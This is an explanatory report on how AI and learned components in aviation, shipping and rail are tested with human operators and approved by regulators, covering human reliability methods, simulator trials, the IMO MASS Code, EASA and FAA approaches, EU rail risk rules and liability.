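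Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against later research. They screened about 25,000 papers and found 180 that met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six slightly and added two, distraction and time of day. Distraction makes errors up to four times as likely, and errors are 2.4 times as likely at the worst hour, around 3 a.m., as at the best. Williams was reviewing his own method, but the search was broad, and he and Bell acknowledge that evidence on several conditions is thin.

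Bell and Williams also excluded studies that measured only reaction time. This matters for takeovers, where an operator may do the right thing too late. HEART includes time shortage as a condition, but only measured response times can show how many officers would complete a turn within 3 minutes.

Specialists have adapted HEART to particular jobs. The Railway Action Reliability Assessment (RARA) uses task types and conditions from rail work, and the Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA) does the same for air traffic control. At sea, *A practical application of the Hierarchical Task Analysis (HTA)* (Navas de Maya, Komianos and colleagues, 2022) applies HEART to a passenger vessel crew's actions after detecting a fire. A tailored version reduces the guesswork in choosing a task type. But there is little operating data on how often people miss a learned component's errors, so human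 error rates for work with an AI co-pilot would have to come largely from experiments or be inferred from older automation.

### Testing operators in a simulator

The most direct evidence comes from making the AI fail in a realistic simulator and recording how the operators respond. The trial has to reproduce the cause of the failure and everything that follows from it. Boeing's tests were flawed because they reproduced only the one movement that the engineers were interested in.

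The operators tested should also resemble those who will use the system. A test pilot who helped develop an AI co-pilot knows how it tends to fail, unlike an airline pilot who completed a short course six months ago. GAMA recommends validating assumptions about the crew with a representative set of pilots, and testing each system alone and with the rest of the cockpit.

The injected errors should include some that the AI does not report. In a trial of a lookout camera, engineers could remove a small boat from the display while leaving it visible on radar and through the window. They would also need many cases in which the AI is right, because an officer who rejects every course the machine proposes will catch all its errors but makes the machine useless and may override a correct manoeuvre.

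The first error each person encounters is the most informative, because afterwards they expect another. Even at the first error, people are more alert in an experiment than in normal service, so the results probably overstate how well they would normally perform.

Eye-tracking helps explain why officers missed an error. If they never looked at the radar, the display may be in the wrong place. If they looked at a boat's echo but did not react, the information may be unclear. If they noticed the boat and waited for the machine to turn, they may not have known who was supposed to act. Eye-tracking can't show what officers understood, so researchers also need to interview them afterwards.

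Workload ratings show whether the operator had capacity to spare. They can reveal a design that demands too much, but a low rating doesn't prove that the operator is checking the machine, because an officer who has stopped paying attention may also report a low workload.

Even a well-designed trial can support only a modest claim about reliability. If 30 crews face a failure and all handle it correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 crew in 10 would mishandle it. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would mishandle it, about 30,000 crews would all have to handle it correctly. EASA's reduced-crew study recruited only five crews in ten months for one of its experiments.

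This limits how much credit engineers can justify giving the crew for catching faults. If the evidence shows only that the crew will miss a fault no more than 1 time in 10, and the uncorrected fault would destroy the aircraft, the equipment may cause that fault no more than once in 100 million hours. If engineers assume 1 in 10,000 instead, the limit loosens to once in 100,000 hours. A small trial can show that an assumption is unrealistic, but engineers cannot use it to justify relying mostly on the human for safety.

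### The flight-deck rule and its missing pass mark

The main airworthiness rule on this subject is section 25.1302, which is nearly identical in Europe's CS-25 and the US regulations (14 CFR). It requires that a trained crew be able to perform all their tasks safely with the flight-deck equipment, whether each item is used alone or with others. Information must be clear and arrive in time, the equipment must behave predictably, and the crew must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also let the crew manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

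When the FAA proposed its version of the rule in 2011, it expected the rule to match European requirements without affecting how manufacturers already designed aircraft. Applicants need more evidence for equipment that is novel, complex or closely connected to other systems, and an AI co-pilot would probably be all three.

Section 25.1302 sets no numerical pass mark, such as a maximum share of crews who may miss an error, so the applicant and the regulator have to agree on what is acceptable. A single number would be hard to apply to everything from a radio panel to an autopilot, but if no pass mark is set before the trial, a manufacturer may be tempted to explain away a poor result.

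In FAA guidance on autopilot failures in cruise, the test pilot waits 3 seconds after recognising the fault before starting to recover, and the aircraft must still be safe. This tests whether the aircraft can tolerate that delay, but not whether an ordinary crew would recognise the fault.

Operators' experience could help check the assumptions in a safety assessment. The FAA (2022) reports that a committee recommended telling airlines what these assumptions are and using their feedback to test them. If an assessment assumes that pilots will notice a certain error within 5 seconds, an airline could compare this with its flight recordings and simulator training. The FAA replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policy and standards on the human-machine interface.

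### An air traffic controller's exam for machines

Human training courses already have pass marks, so researchers have tried using one such course to test AI agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses the Basic course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, gives new trainees. The course lasts five months and follows the UK regulator's requirements.

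The researchers rebuilt the course's exercises in their own simulator. Developers could practise on about 30 of them but could not see the final test exercises. Each agent then directed traffic through fictional airspace in three half-hour tests. College instructors graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and a certified assessor reviewed their reports and decided whether each was satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, which trainees must also master.

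Carvell and colleagues call both candidates AI agents, but neither was built with machine learning. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes. The table shows the assessor's decisions, where "yes" means the agent was satisfactory in that area.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
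|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed, although the revised Hawk failed only in safety. The assessor's expert judgement was useful because it caught safety problems that a program counting only separation violations would have missed. Neither agent let aircraft come closer than the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. But trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six cases in which it failed to ensure separation in this way.

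The instructors' grades were reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is clearly better than chance, and they were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading humans. Individual instructors still differed noticeably, which is a good reason to have several reports and a separate assessor.

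### Whether a machine's pass means the same

An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to occur together. A trainee who handles three difficult exercises can normally also understand an unusual request, recognise a broken display and ask for help. Examiners can't assume this of a machine, which may perform perfectly in the exercises and still fail at something so easy for people that no examiner thought to test it.

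If 50 desks run the same software, they all have the same weakness, and the same unusual weather could affect many of them at once. When one human controller has a bad habit, colleagues at other desks probably do not share it. A standard that is acceptable for one trainee may therefore be too low for a program that replaces many.

Developers also revised Hawk after reading the assessor's comments. Human trainees learn from feedback too, but a programmer can add a rule that fixes only the criticised case. A pass would be more convincing on new exercises that the developers had no feedback on. Examiners can test a machine on thousands of exercises instead of three, but they would have to automate most of the grading, which might miss the nuances that the instructors noticed.

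A human exam is therefore most useful as a minimum requirement for a machine. A machine that passes still needs tests designed around its own ways of failing. Similarly, a licence shows that an officer can navigate a ship, but supervising a machine that navigates is a different task, and the officer may never have been tested on it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The supervisor must understand when to act and have enough control to do so. The paper also lists training, display design and available time among the factors that matter. The supervisor therefore needs information, time, competence and the power to intervene. The table suggests how engineers could test each of these for an AI co-pilot on a ship.

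| Condition | Possible test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Remove a vessel from the camera display but leave it on radar | Officers look at the radar but can't tell that the camera has missed something |
| Time | Measure how many officers complete the turn before the last safe moment | The average officer succeeds, but the slowest run out of time |
| Competence | Mix correct and incorrect proposals after the normal training course | Officers accept wrong courses or reject right ones |
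| Power to intervene | Have officers override the machine in mid-turn and with backup steering selected | The ship doesn't respond, or the machine resumes its own course |

All four conditions must hold at once. If each holds in 95 per cent of cases and they are independent, all four hold together in only 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent. Separate tests can therefore all give good results even though the whole arrangement fails about one time in five. The 737 MAX pilots had the power to intervene, because they had switches that could stop MCAS. But several alarms obscured the information they needed, and MCAS could start pushing the nose down again only 5 seconds after each correction.

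Engineers should also compare the human-machine pair with the machine alone, because a supervisor can introduce errors as well as catch them. Suppose a machine alone would cause 10 collisions in a large set of simulated encounters. An officer prevents eight of them but causes three new ones by overriding correct manoeuvres. That leaves five collisions, a reduction of 50 per cent, whereas counting only the prevented collisions would give 80 per cent.

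If operators fail such a test, engineers can improve the display, give an earlier warning or change the training, and then test again. If none of that works, they have to rate the failure in the safety assessment as if nobody would correct it. That rating would have ruled out letting a single faulty sensor trigger MCAS.

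## How regulators approve such systems in the air, at sea and on rail

Once a developer has tested the machine and its operators, a regulator must decide whether the results are good enough. Suppose a company has built an AI that detects obstacles with cameras and either proposes an avoiding action or carries it out. In the air it looks for other aircraft, at sea for other vessels, and on rail for people and vehicles on the track. The table shows the usual route to approval in each sector.

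| | Aircraft | Ship | Main-line train in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The manufacturer, or a company that modifies aircraft | A "submitter", such as the owner or shipyard | The manufacturer or railway company |
| What they file | Safety assessment, test results, evidence about the crew | Operating concept, risk assessment, division of tasks, test results | Hazard record, safety case, proof of compatibility |
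| Who judges it | EASA or the FAA | The flag state, or a classification society acting for it | An independent assessor, then the European or national rail authority |
| What happens afterwards | Manufacturer and operator report and correct faults | Surveyors inspect the ship every year, and its systems log their decisions | The railway company monitors the risks under the national authority's supervision |

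No sector has a complete set of binding rules for learned components yet. Aviation has a detailed draft, shipping has a voluntary code, and railways apply general rules that hardly mention AI.

### EASA's draft rules for aircraft

A manufacturer that wants to put the detector in a new airliner applies to EASA for a type certificate. To add it to an existing model, the company applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the modification. EASA and the applicant agree on which requirements apply and how to show that the design meets them. If the requirements do not cover a new feature, EASA can write special conditions for that project.

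In November 2025 EASA published a general framework for AI as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment that is not yet binding. It covers data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2, so it would apply both to a detector that proposes a climb (Level 1) and to one that flies the climb while the pilot can override it (Level 2).

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA will at first limit how critical an AI system may be and bar systems from learning while in service, as in its 2024 guidance. The company could retrain its detector offline, but would have to put each new version through a documented change process.

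EASA plans to scale the evidence it requires to both the AI's authority and the harm a failure could do. A detector that only gives advice has little authority, but it could cause a crash if it wrongly told a crew to descend near the ground. The limit on criticality probably rules out a learned detector that replaces TCAS on an airliner. The detector would have a better chance of approval as an addition, with TCAS and the crew's own lookout still in place.

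In its paper for the Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA suggests that, before discussing a detailed approval route, an authority could ask what the system must not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal and borderline conditions, and whether the human's expected role is realistic. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. For the detector, the company would therefore have to show that pilots can reject bad advice in the time available.

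After approval, companies would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records. False alarms are fairly easy to count because the crew sees them, but a missed aircraft usually goes unrecorded unless it comes close enough for someone to report it. Companies could compare the detector's output with recorded transponder signals, but that would not reveal missed gliders or balloons without transponders, the traffic for which the detector is most needed.

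The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI any operational authority in safety-critical work. It also told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or trace, are unsuitable for such uses. Read strictly, this would exclude almost any neural network that interprets camera images, including one that only advises. The association also demands that AI meet the same safety standard as other equipment, which is easier to satisfy because engineers can limit what the network is allowed to do.

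### What is still missing in Europe

The first proposal sets general requirements but does not connect them to the existing rules for airworthiness, flight operations or air traffic control. EASA has left that to a second proposal, which was expected in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA's September paper lists the first proposal and other recent work but not the second, which had probably not been published by then. Until EASA completes both proposals, an applicant can use the first as a guide but still has to agree the details project by project.

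Level 3, in which the AI operates with limited or no real-time human intervention, is at an earlier stage. EASA says the user may be in a remote location or not present at all during these operations. In June 2026 it published proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, which explores Level 3 and adds guidance on reinforcement learning. The consultation closed on 12 August. The final version will be guidance rather than law, so it will not by itself permit an aircraft to avoid traffic without a pilot's supervision.

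Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any of the more independent Level 2 systems before 2035. That would be a forecast, not a legal bar, and could change if the technology or the evidence improves faster than expected.

### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the existing rules, which require equipment to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures within acceptable limits. The FAA expected these rules to be adequate for learned components that stay fixed in service, but said the existing guidance on showing compliance was not, because engineers cannot trace a network's parameters to requirements. Systems that keep learning in flight might need new rules, such as repeated certification.

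The roadmap recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. On a small drone, design assurance level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. For aircraft operations, the FAA suggests starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. The company could therefore try its detector on drones first, but the results would only partly apply to airliners, which approach other aircraft much faster and need to detect them from farther away.

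The FAA also rejects the idea of AI as a crew member, writing that AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". One reason is that pilots who think of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a human would. The other is that a machine cannot be responsible. If automation takes over a pilot's work, responsibility for that work moves to the system's designer.

EASA's framework covers ethics as well as safety, but the FAA's roadmap covers ethics only where it affects safety. The FAA's example is a pilot-health monitor that works less well for some ethnic groups. The designer would have to show that the monitor works for all pilots.

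The FAA handles individual projects through issue papers, in which it and the applicant set out a question that the rules do not settle, their positions on it and how they resolve it. This lets them fit the evidence to one function. For the altitude adviser, for example, Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on evidence at DAL D. But the next company may not know what the FAA accepted, because issue papers often contain confidential details. The FAA acknowledged in the roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods made it harder to bring products to market.

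Since 2024 the agency has mainly published sponsored research on learned components, including the June 2026 report that recommended new standards specific to AI. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have issued a general rule or advisory circular on approving learned components.

### A code of goals for ships

IMO writes international rules, but each ship is approved by its flag state, the country where the owner registers it. IMO's MASS Code, adopted in May 2026, gives flag states a common procedure they can use voluntarily from 1 July.

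The Code applies to cargo ships covered by the main safety convention, SOLAS. These are broadly ships of at least 500 gross tons on international voyages. It excludes passenger ships, so it would not cover Japan's autonomous ferry. It also applies only where the flag state considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient. A detector that proposes a course to a full bridge crew might therefore need only ordinary equipment approval, while one that steers the ship by itself would be more likely to come under the Code.

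Goerlandt, in *Risk assessment validity in the MASS Code*, describes a three-layer structure of goals, functional requirements and expected performances. For the obstacle detector, these are roughly as follows:

- The goal is safe navigation.
- The functional requirement is a means of acting under the collision regulations to prevent collisions and groundings.
- The expected performances are that the ship acts in time, bases its action on an assessment of the risk, and does not create another intolerable danger by turning.

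The Code does not specify how far away the system must detect a small boat or how many boats it may miss. This leaves designers free to choose cameras, radar or both, but the submitter and the flag state must agree on a pass mark. Two flag states could set different pass marks for the same detector. If the ship changes flag, its certificate lapses and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies.

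The general criterion is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Accident statistics alone cannot show that a new system meets it. Suppose comparable conventional ships have one serious collision in 500 ship-years. By the formula for failure-free testing, the company would need about 1,500 ship-years without a serious collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that its ships are no worse. That would take a fleet of ten ships 150 years. The flag state will therefore have to rely mostly on simulations, trials and the risk assessment.

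### From operating concept to certificate

The MASS Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap:

1. The submitter files an operating concept, which describes the ship, where and in what conditions it will sail, which functions are autonomous and who supervises them. It also files an outline design and a high-level risk assessment.
2. For preliminary approval, it adds a full risk assessment, a summary of who does what in normal and emergency situations, a list of departures from existing rules, and a test plan.
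3. The submitter tests the individual systems and then the whole ship. Simulation may support full-scale tests but should not replace them.
4. For final approval, the submitter links the results to the test plan and explains why the ship is as safe as a conventional one. The ship then undergoes an initial survey.
5. During operation, surveyors inspect the ship every year, and the owner repeats the relevant part of the risk assessment if the operating concept changes.

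The test plan must cover incorrect and unexpected inputs. To test the detector, engineers could freeze the camera image while the radar keeps updating, and check whether the system detects the frozen image. The risk assessment must also consider events that affect several systems at once, such as fog, which can block the view of both the camera and the officer.

A flag state can issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area before the full-scale test. The submitter must already have tested the individual systems, and the ship should have extra safeguards during the trial. An IMO drafting group proposed interim certificates and data logging to support early operations and accident investigations, according to a position paper by IACS (2026), the association of the main classification societies.

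The ship's systems must keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. For the obstacle detector, this should include the camera recordings, the network's detections and the proposed course. If the log held only the final course, investigators could not tell whether the AI had failed to detect a boat or had detected it and chosen a bad manoeuvre.

### The duty to understand, verify and override

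Under the Code, the crew and remote operators who manage the ship must be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene. They must have ample time and enough information to take control. The override for autonomous navigation must be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. A stop button that relies on the same computer as the detector would not meet the independence requirement.

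The Code's provision that software should be explainable for all its decisions is harder to meet, because nobody can fully explain how a neural network interprets an image. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, proposes that an explanation is enough if it allows the operator to make an informed judgement about whether the output is reliable in the current conditions, even if the operator can't reconstruct each calculation. The detector could show the estimated position of each vessel, which sensors support it and whether visibility is within the detector's ODD. This reading is sensible, but flag states may interpret the provision differently.

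In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on an advanced draft of the Code, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between autonomy and required human oversight. However, the adopted definition of "autonomous" does not rule out supervision, because a detector can decide on an action by itself while an officer watches and can stop it. Friedman is right that the Code leaves little room for a ship to run without human involvement, because the people in charge must always be ready to take over.

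The Code also does not say when a collision-avoidance manoeuvre by a system acting by itself becomes a change to the voyage plan. The navigation system may take action to avoid a collision, but it may not modify the plan without the master's approval. A small turn that soon returns the ship to its route probably counts as avoidance, while a long detour around a fishing fleet looks more like a new plan. The operating concept would have to define the boundary, or the system might wait for permission when it should turn.

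### Approving the centre on shore

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The certificate's record describes the operating concept, any restrictions on the centre, and the data link quality that the flag state has accepted. If an operator approved to control one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review its original assumptions. This review is useful because simulator participants who supervised three ships performed worse than those who supervised one.

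Under the Code, only one location may control a ship at any time, and both the ship and the remote centre must show which one it is. On the *John S. McCain*, a fatal collision occurred partly because there was no clear indication of who was steering. The Code also calls for remote operators to take part in validating the system in realistic situations before certification, but it does not set how many must take part or how many may fail.

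Each ship also has a document stating the minimum staff needed on board and ashore. A centre that serves ships from several countries needs an overall staffing plan that every flag state concerned has approved. This should prevent a flag state from counting an operator as available for its ship when that person is busy with another country's vessel.

### What classification societies do

Flag states often authorise classification societies to inspect and certify ships, and the MASS Code allows this for both ships and remote centres. The societies' technical rules can supply details that the Code leaves out, such as test methods for a sensor.

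The societies also helped to finish the Code. IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), submitted jointly with Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, proposed small corrections to make the draft consistent.

Delegating approval to classification societies concentrates scarce expertise where it is needed. But one society may write the rules for a detector, approve the product and later certify the ship that carries it, while the shipowner pays for much of the work. If the society's test misses a weakness in the detector's network, later approvals may rely on the same flawed result. The flag state remains responsible for checking the society's work, so it needs some experts of its own.

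### When the ship rules could become binding

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives this timetable:

- In December 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee, at its 112th session (MSC 112), is due to set up a working group on how to collect experience with the voluntary Code.
- In 2028 IMO plans to develop the mandatory version.
- It expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

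DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes 2032 as the earliest date and says the committee may have to revisit the timetable. It adds that IMO can adopt the binding code before the experience-building phase is complete. IMO would then not have to wait indefinitely for data, but it might make the rules permanent before it knows whether they work.

The value of the trial phase will depend on what data IMO collects. Serious collisions are rare, so counting voyages without accidents would provide little evidence of safety. Leite Neves da Luz suggests testing attempted overrides under time pressure, poor data links and simultaneous alerts from several ships, with particular attention to near misses and failed interventions. Companies may be reluctant to report these if competitors or prosecutors could use the reports against them.

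### Three ways to accept a risk on the railway

A company that wants to install the detector on a European main-line train has to follow the EU's common safety method for risk assessment, set out in Regulation 402/2013. The party making the change, called the proposer, first decides whether the change is significant, based on factors such as its novelty, its complexity and how bad a failure could be. Relying on a detector instead of the driver's eyes would almost certainly be a significant change.

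The proposer then lists the hazards and shows that it controls each one in at least one of three ways: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe, or estimating the risk explicitly.

For a learned obstacle detector, the first two are difficult to apply. There is no widely accepted code of practice for neural networks that watch the track, although specifications such as the one from safe.trAIn could become part of one. Driverless main-line trains also have almost no service record to compare it with. The company could compare the detector with human drivers, but it would need to know how often drivers miss people, vehicles and animals in the same conditions.

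That leaves explicit estimation. For a technical failure that could directly kill at least one person but would typically affect very few, the method accepts a rate of one in 10 million operating hours without further reduction. Suppose a train encounters an obstacle once in 1,000 hours and the detector misses 1 in 10,000:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

To support that miss rate with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 30,000 varied encounters without a miss. The Dutch team reported at least ten runs with its mannequin. It is also unclear how well the limit applies to a neural network. Under the method, engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures and use a careful process to control design errors. If a network overlooks a person while its hardware works perfectly, the failure does not fit neatly into either category.

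An independent assessment body checks how the proposer applied the method and writes a report. The proposer then declares that it has controlled the hazards. The European Union Agency for Railways authorises vehicles that run in several countries. If a vehicle will run in only one country, the applicant can choose the national authority instead. Once the train is in service, the railway company must monitor whether its safety measures work.

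### Where the rail standards stop

Two European rail standards guide how companies show that a system is safe. EN 50126 sets out a life cycle for managing reliability and safety, from concept to retirement. EN 50129 requires a safety case for electronic signalling systems, with reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety. Companies can use the same structure for an obstacle detector, but neither standard covers how to judge training data or show that a neural network will work reliably on unfamiliar images.

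The older software standard, EN 50128, advises against safety-related software that uses AI to correct its own faults. That advice does not cover using a neural network to detect people on the track.

The EU's interoperability rules have covered ATO up to GoA2 since 2023. They specify, for example, how the trackside sends the train its route and timetable, so that equipment from different suppliers works together. They set no requirements for obstacle detection, because at GoA2 a driver still watches the track. They therefore don't cover a learned component that would take over this task.

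Manufacturers can still propose solutions that the interoperability rules do not cover. They have to explain how their design differs, and the European Commission can ask the rail agency for an opinion. This gives the detector a possible route to approval, but the company would have to propose many of the criteria itself.

### How the EU AI Act reaches all three sectors

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For many products these bind the provider directly. For aircraft, ships' equipment and trains, they apply mainly through the laws that already govern each sector:

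| Article of the AI Act | Law it amends | What that law covers |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | Directive 2014/90/EU | Equipment on ships that fly an EU flag |
| 106 | Directive (EU) 2016/797 | Interoperability of main-line railways |
| 108 | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 | Civil aviation |

The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under these laws. A train manufacturer therefore doesn't have to meet the Act's data requirements for the obstacle detector until the rail rules include them. This avoids two approvals for the same brake command, but it makes the protection depend on when the Commission updates each sector's rules.

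Aviation has gone furthest in bringing the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements into its own rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the mandate for its rulemaking project, lists compliance with those requirements as an objective. The project's first result is NPA 2025-07, and EASA wants to extend the framework later to aviation domains that Article 108 of the Act does not cover. At sea, the Act's link to sector law is narrower because the Marine Equipment Directive covers equipment, not the whole ship or its remote operations centre.

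The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act still seems to apply through sector law, since EASA in September continued to describe Article 108 as the link between the Act and aviation law.

### Who answers for the machine's decision

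Under the MASS Code, a human master, on board or ashore, is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. The goal of Kongsberg's Norwegian project is to move the captain ashore eventually. If Norway applied the Code to those ships, the captain could work ashore only once nobody else remained on board.

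US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give that pilot the final say over its operation. European rail law places the main duty to control risks on the railway company and the infrastructure manager, though drivers can still be prosecuted for their own conduct.

The objection to keeping a named person responsible is that they may be blamed for something nobody in their position could have controlled. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the detector turned a ship into another vessel's path 20 seconds before impact, a master on shore might be legally responsible for the voyage but unable to prevent the collision.

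Leite Neves da Luz describes the danger as a capability gap, in which a person has the responsibility but lacks the information, time or authority to carry it out. For example, international law requires the master to help people in distress at sea. A remote master can order the ship to go to them, but may be unable to get them out of the water if the ship carries no equipment that survivors can use without a crew. The Code therefore calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew.

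One argument for naming a duty-holder is that it gives regulators a reason to require that person to have the means to intervene. Under the MASS Code, the responsible master must have those means and operators must have ample time to take over. If nobody held the duty, a company could more easily argue that an override or an extra operator was unnecessary.

This reply is convincing only if flag states refuse to approve ships on which the master cannot realistically act. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, masters said they needed about 3 minutes on average to take over, but several said they needed longer. If a flag state approved an operating concept that allowed 3 minutes, it would hold those masters responsible for a task they could not complete. The Code does not specify how many minutes count as ample.

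Regulatory approval does not decide who pays damages or faces prosecution after an accident. Courts will decide that on the facts under national law. Two cases involving conventional systems show that courts do not always blame the person at the controls. After the Croydon tram crash, a jury acquitted the driver of a health and safety offence in 2023, while the operator and Transport for London pleaded guilty and were fined a total of £14 million. In the Air France 447 case, the appeal court convicted the airline and the manufacturer.

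When a system has a learned component, such judgements may depend heavily on the logs. Logs in which the AI reported clear water until 20 seconds before the collision would support a master who says there was no time to intervene. That defence would be much weaker if the AI had warned of the vessel for 10 minutes.
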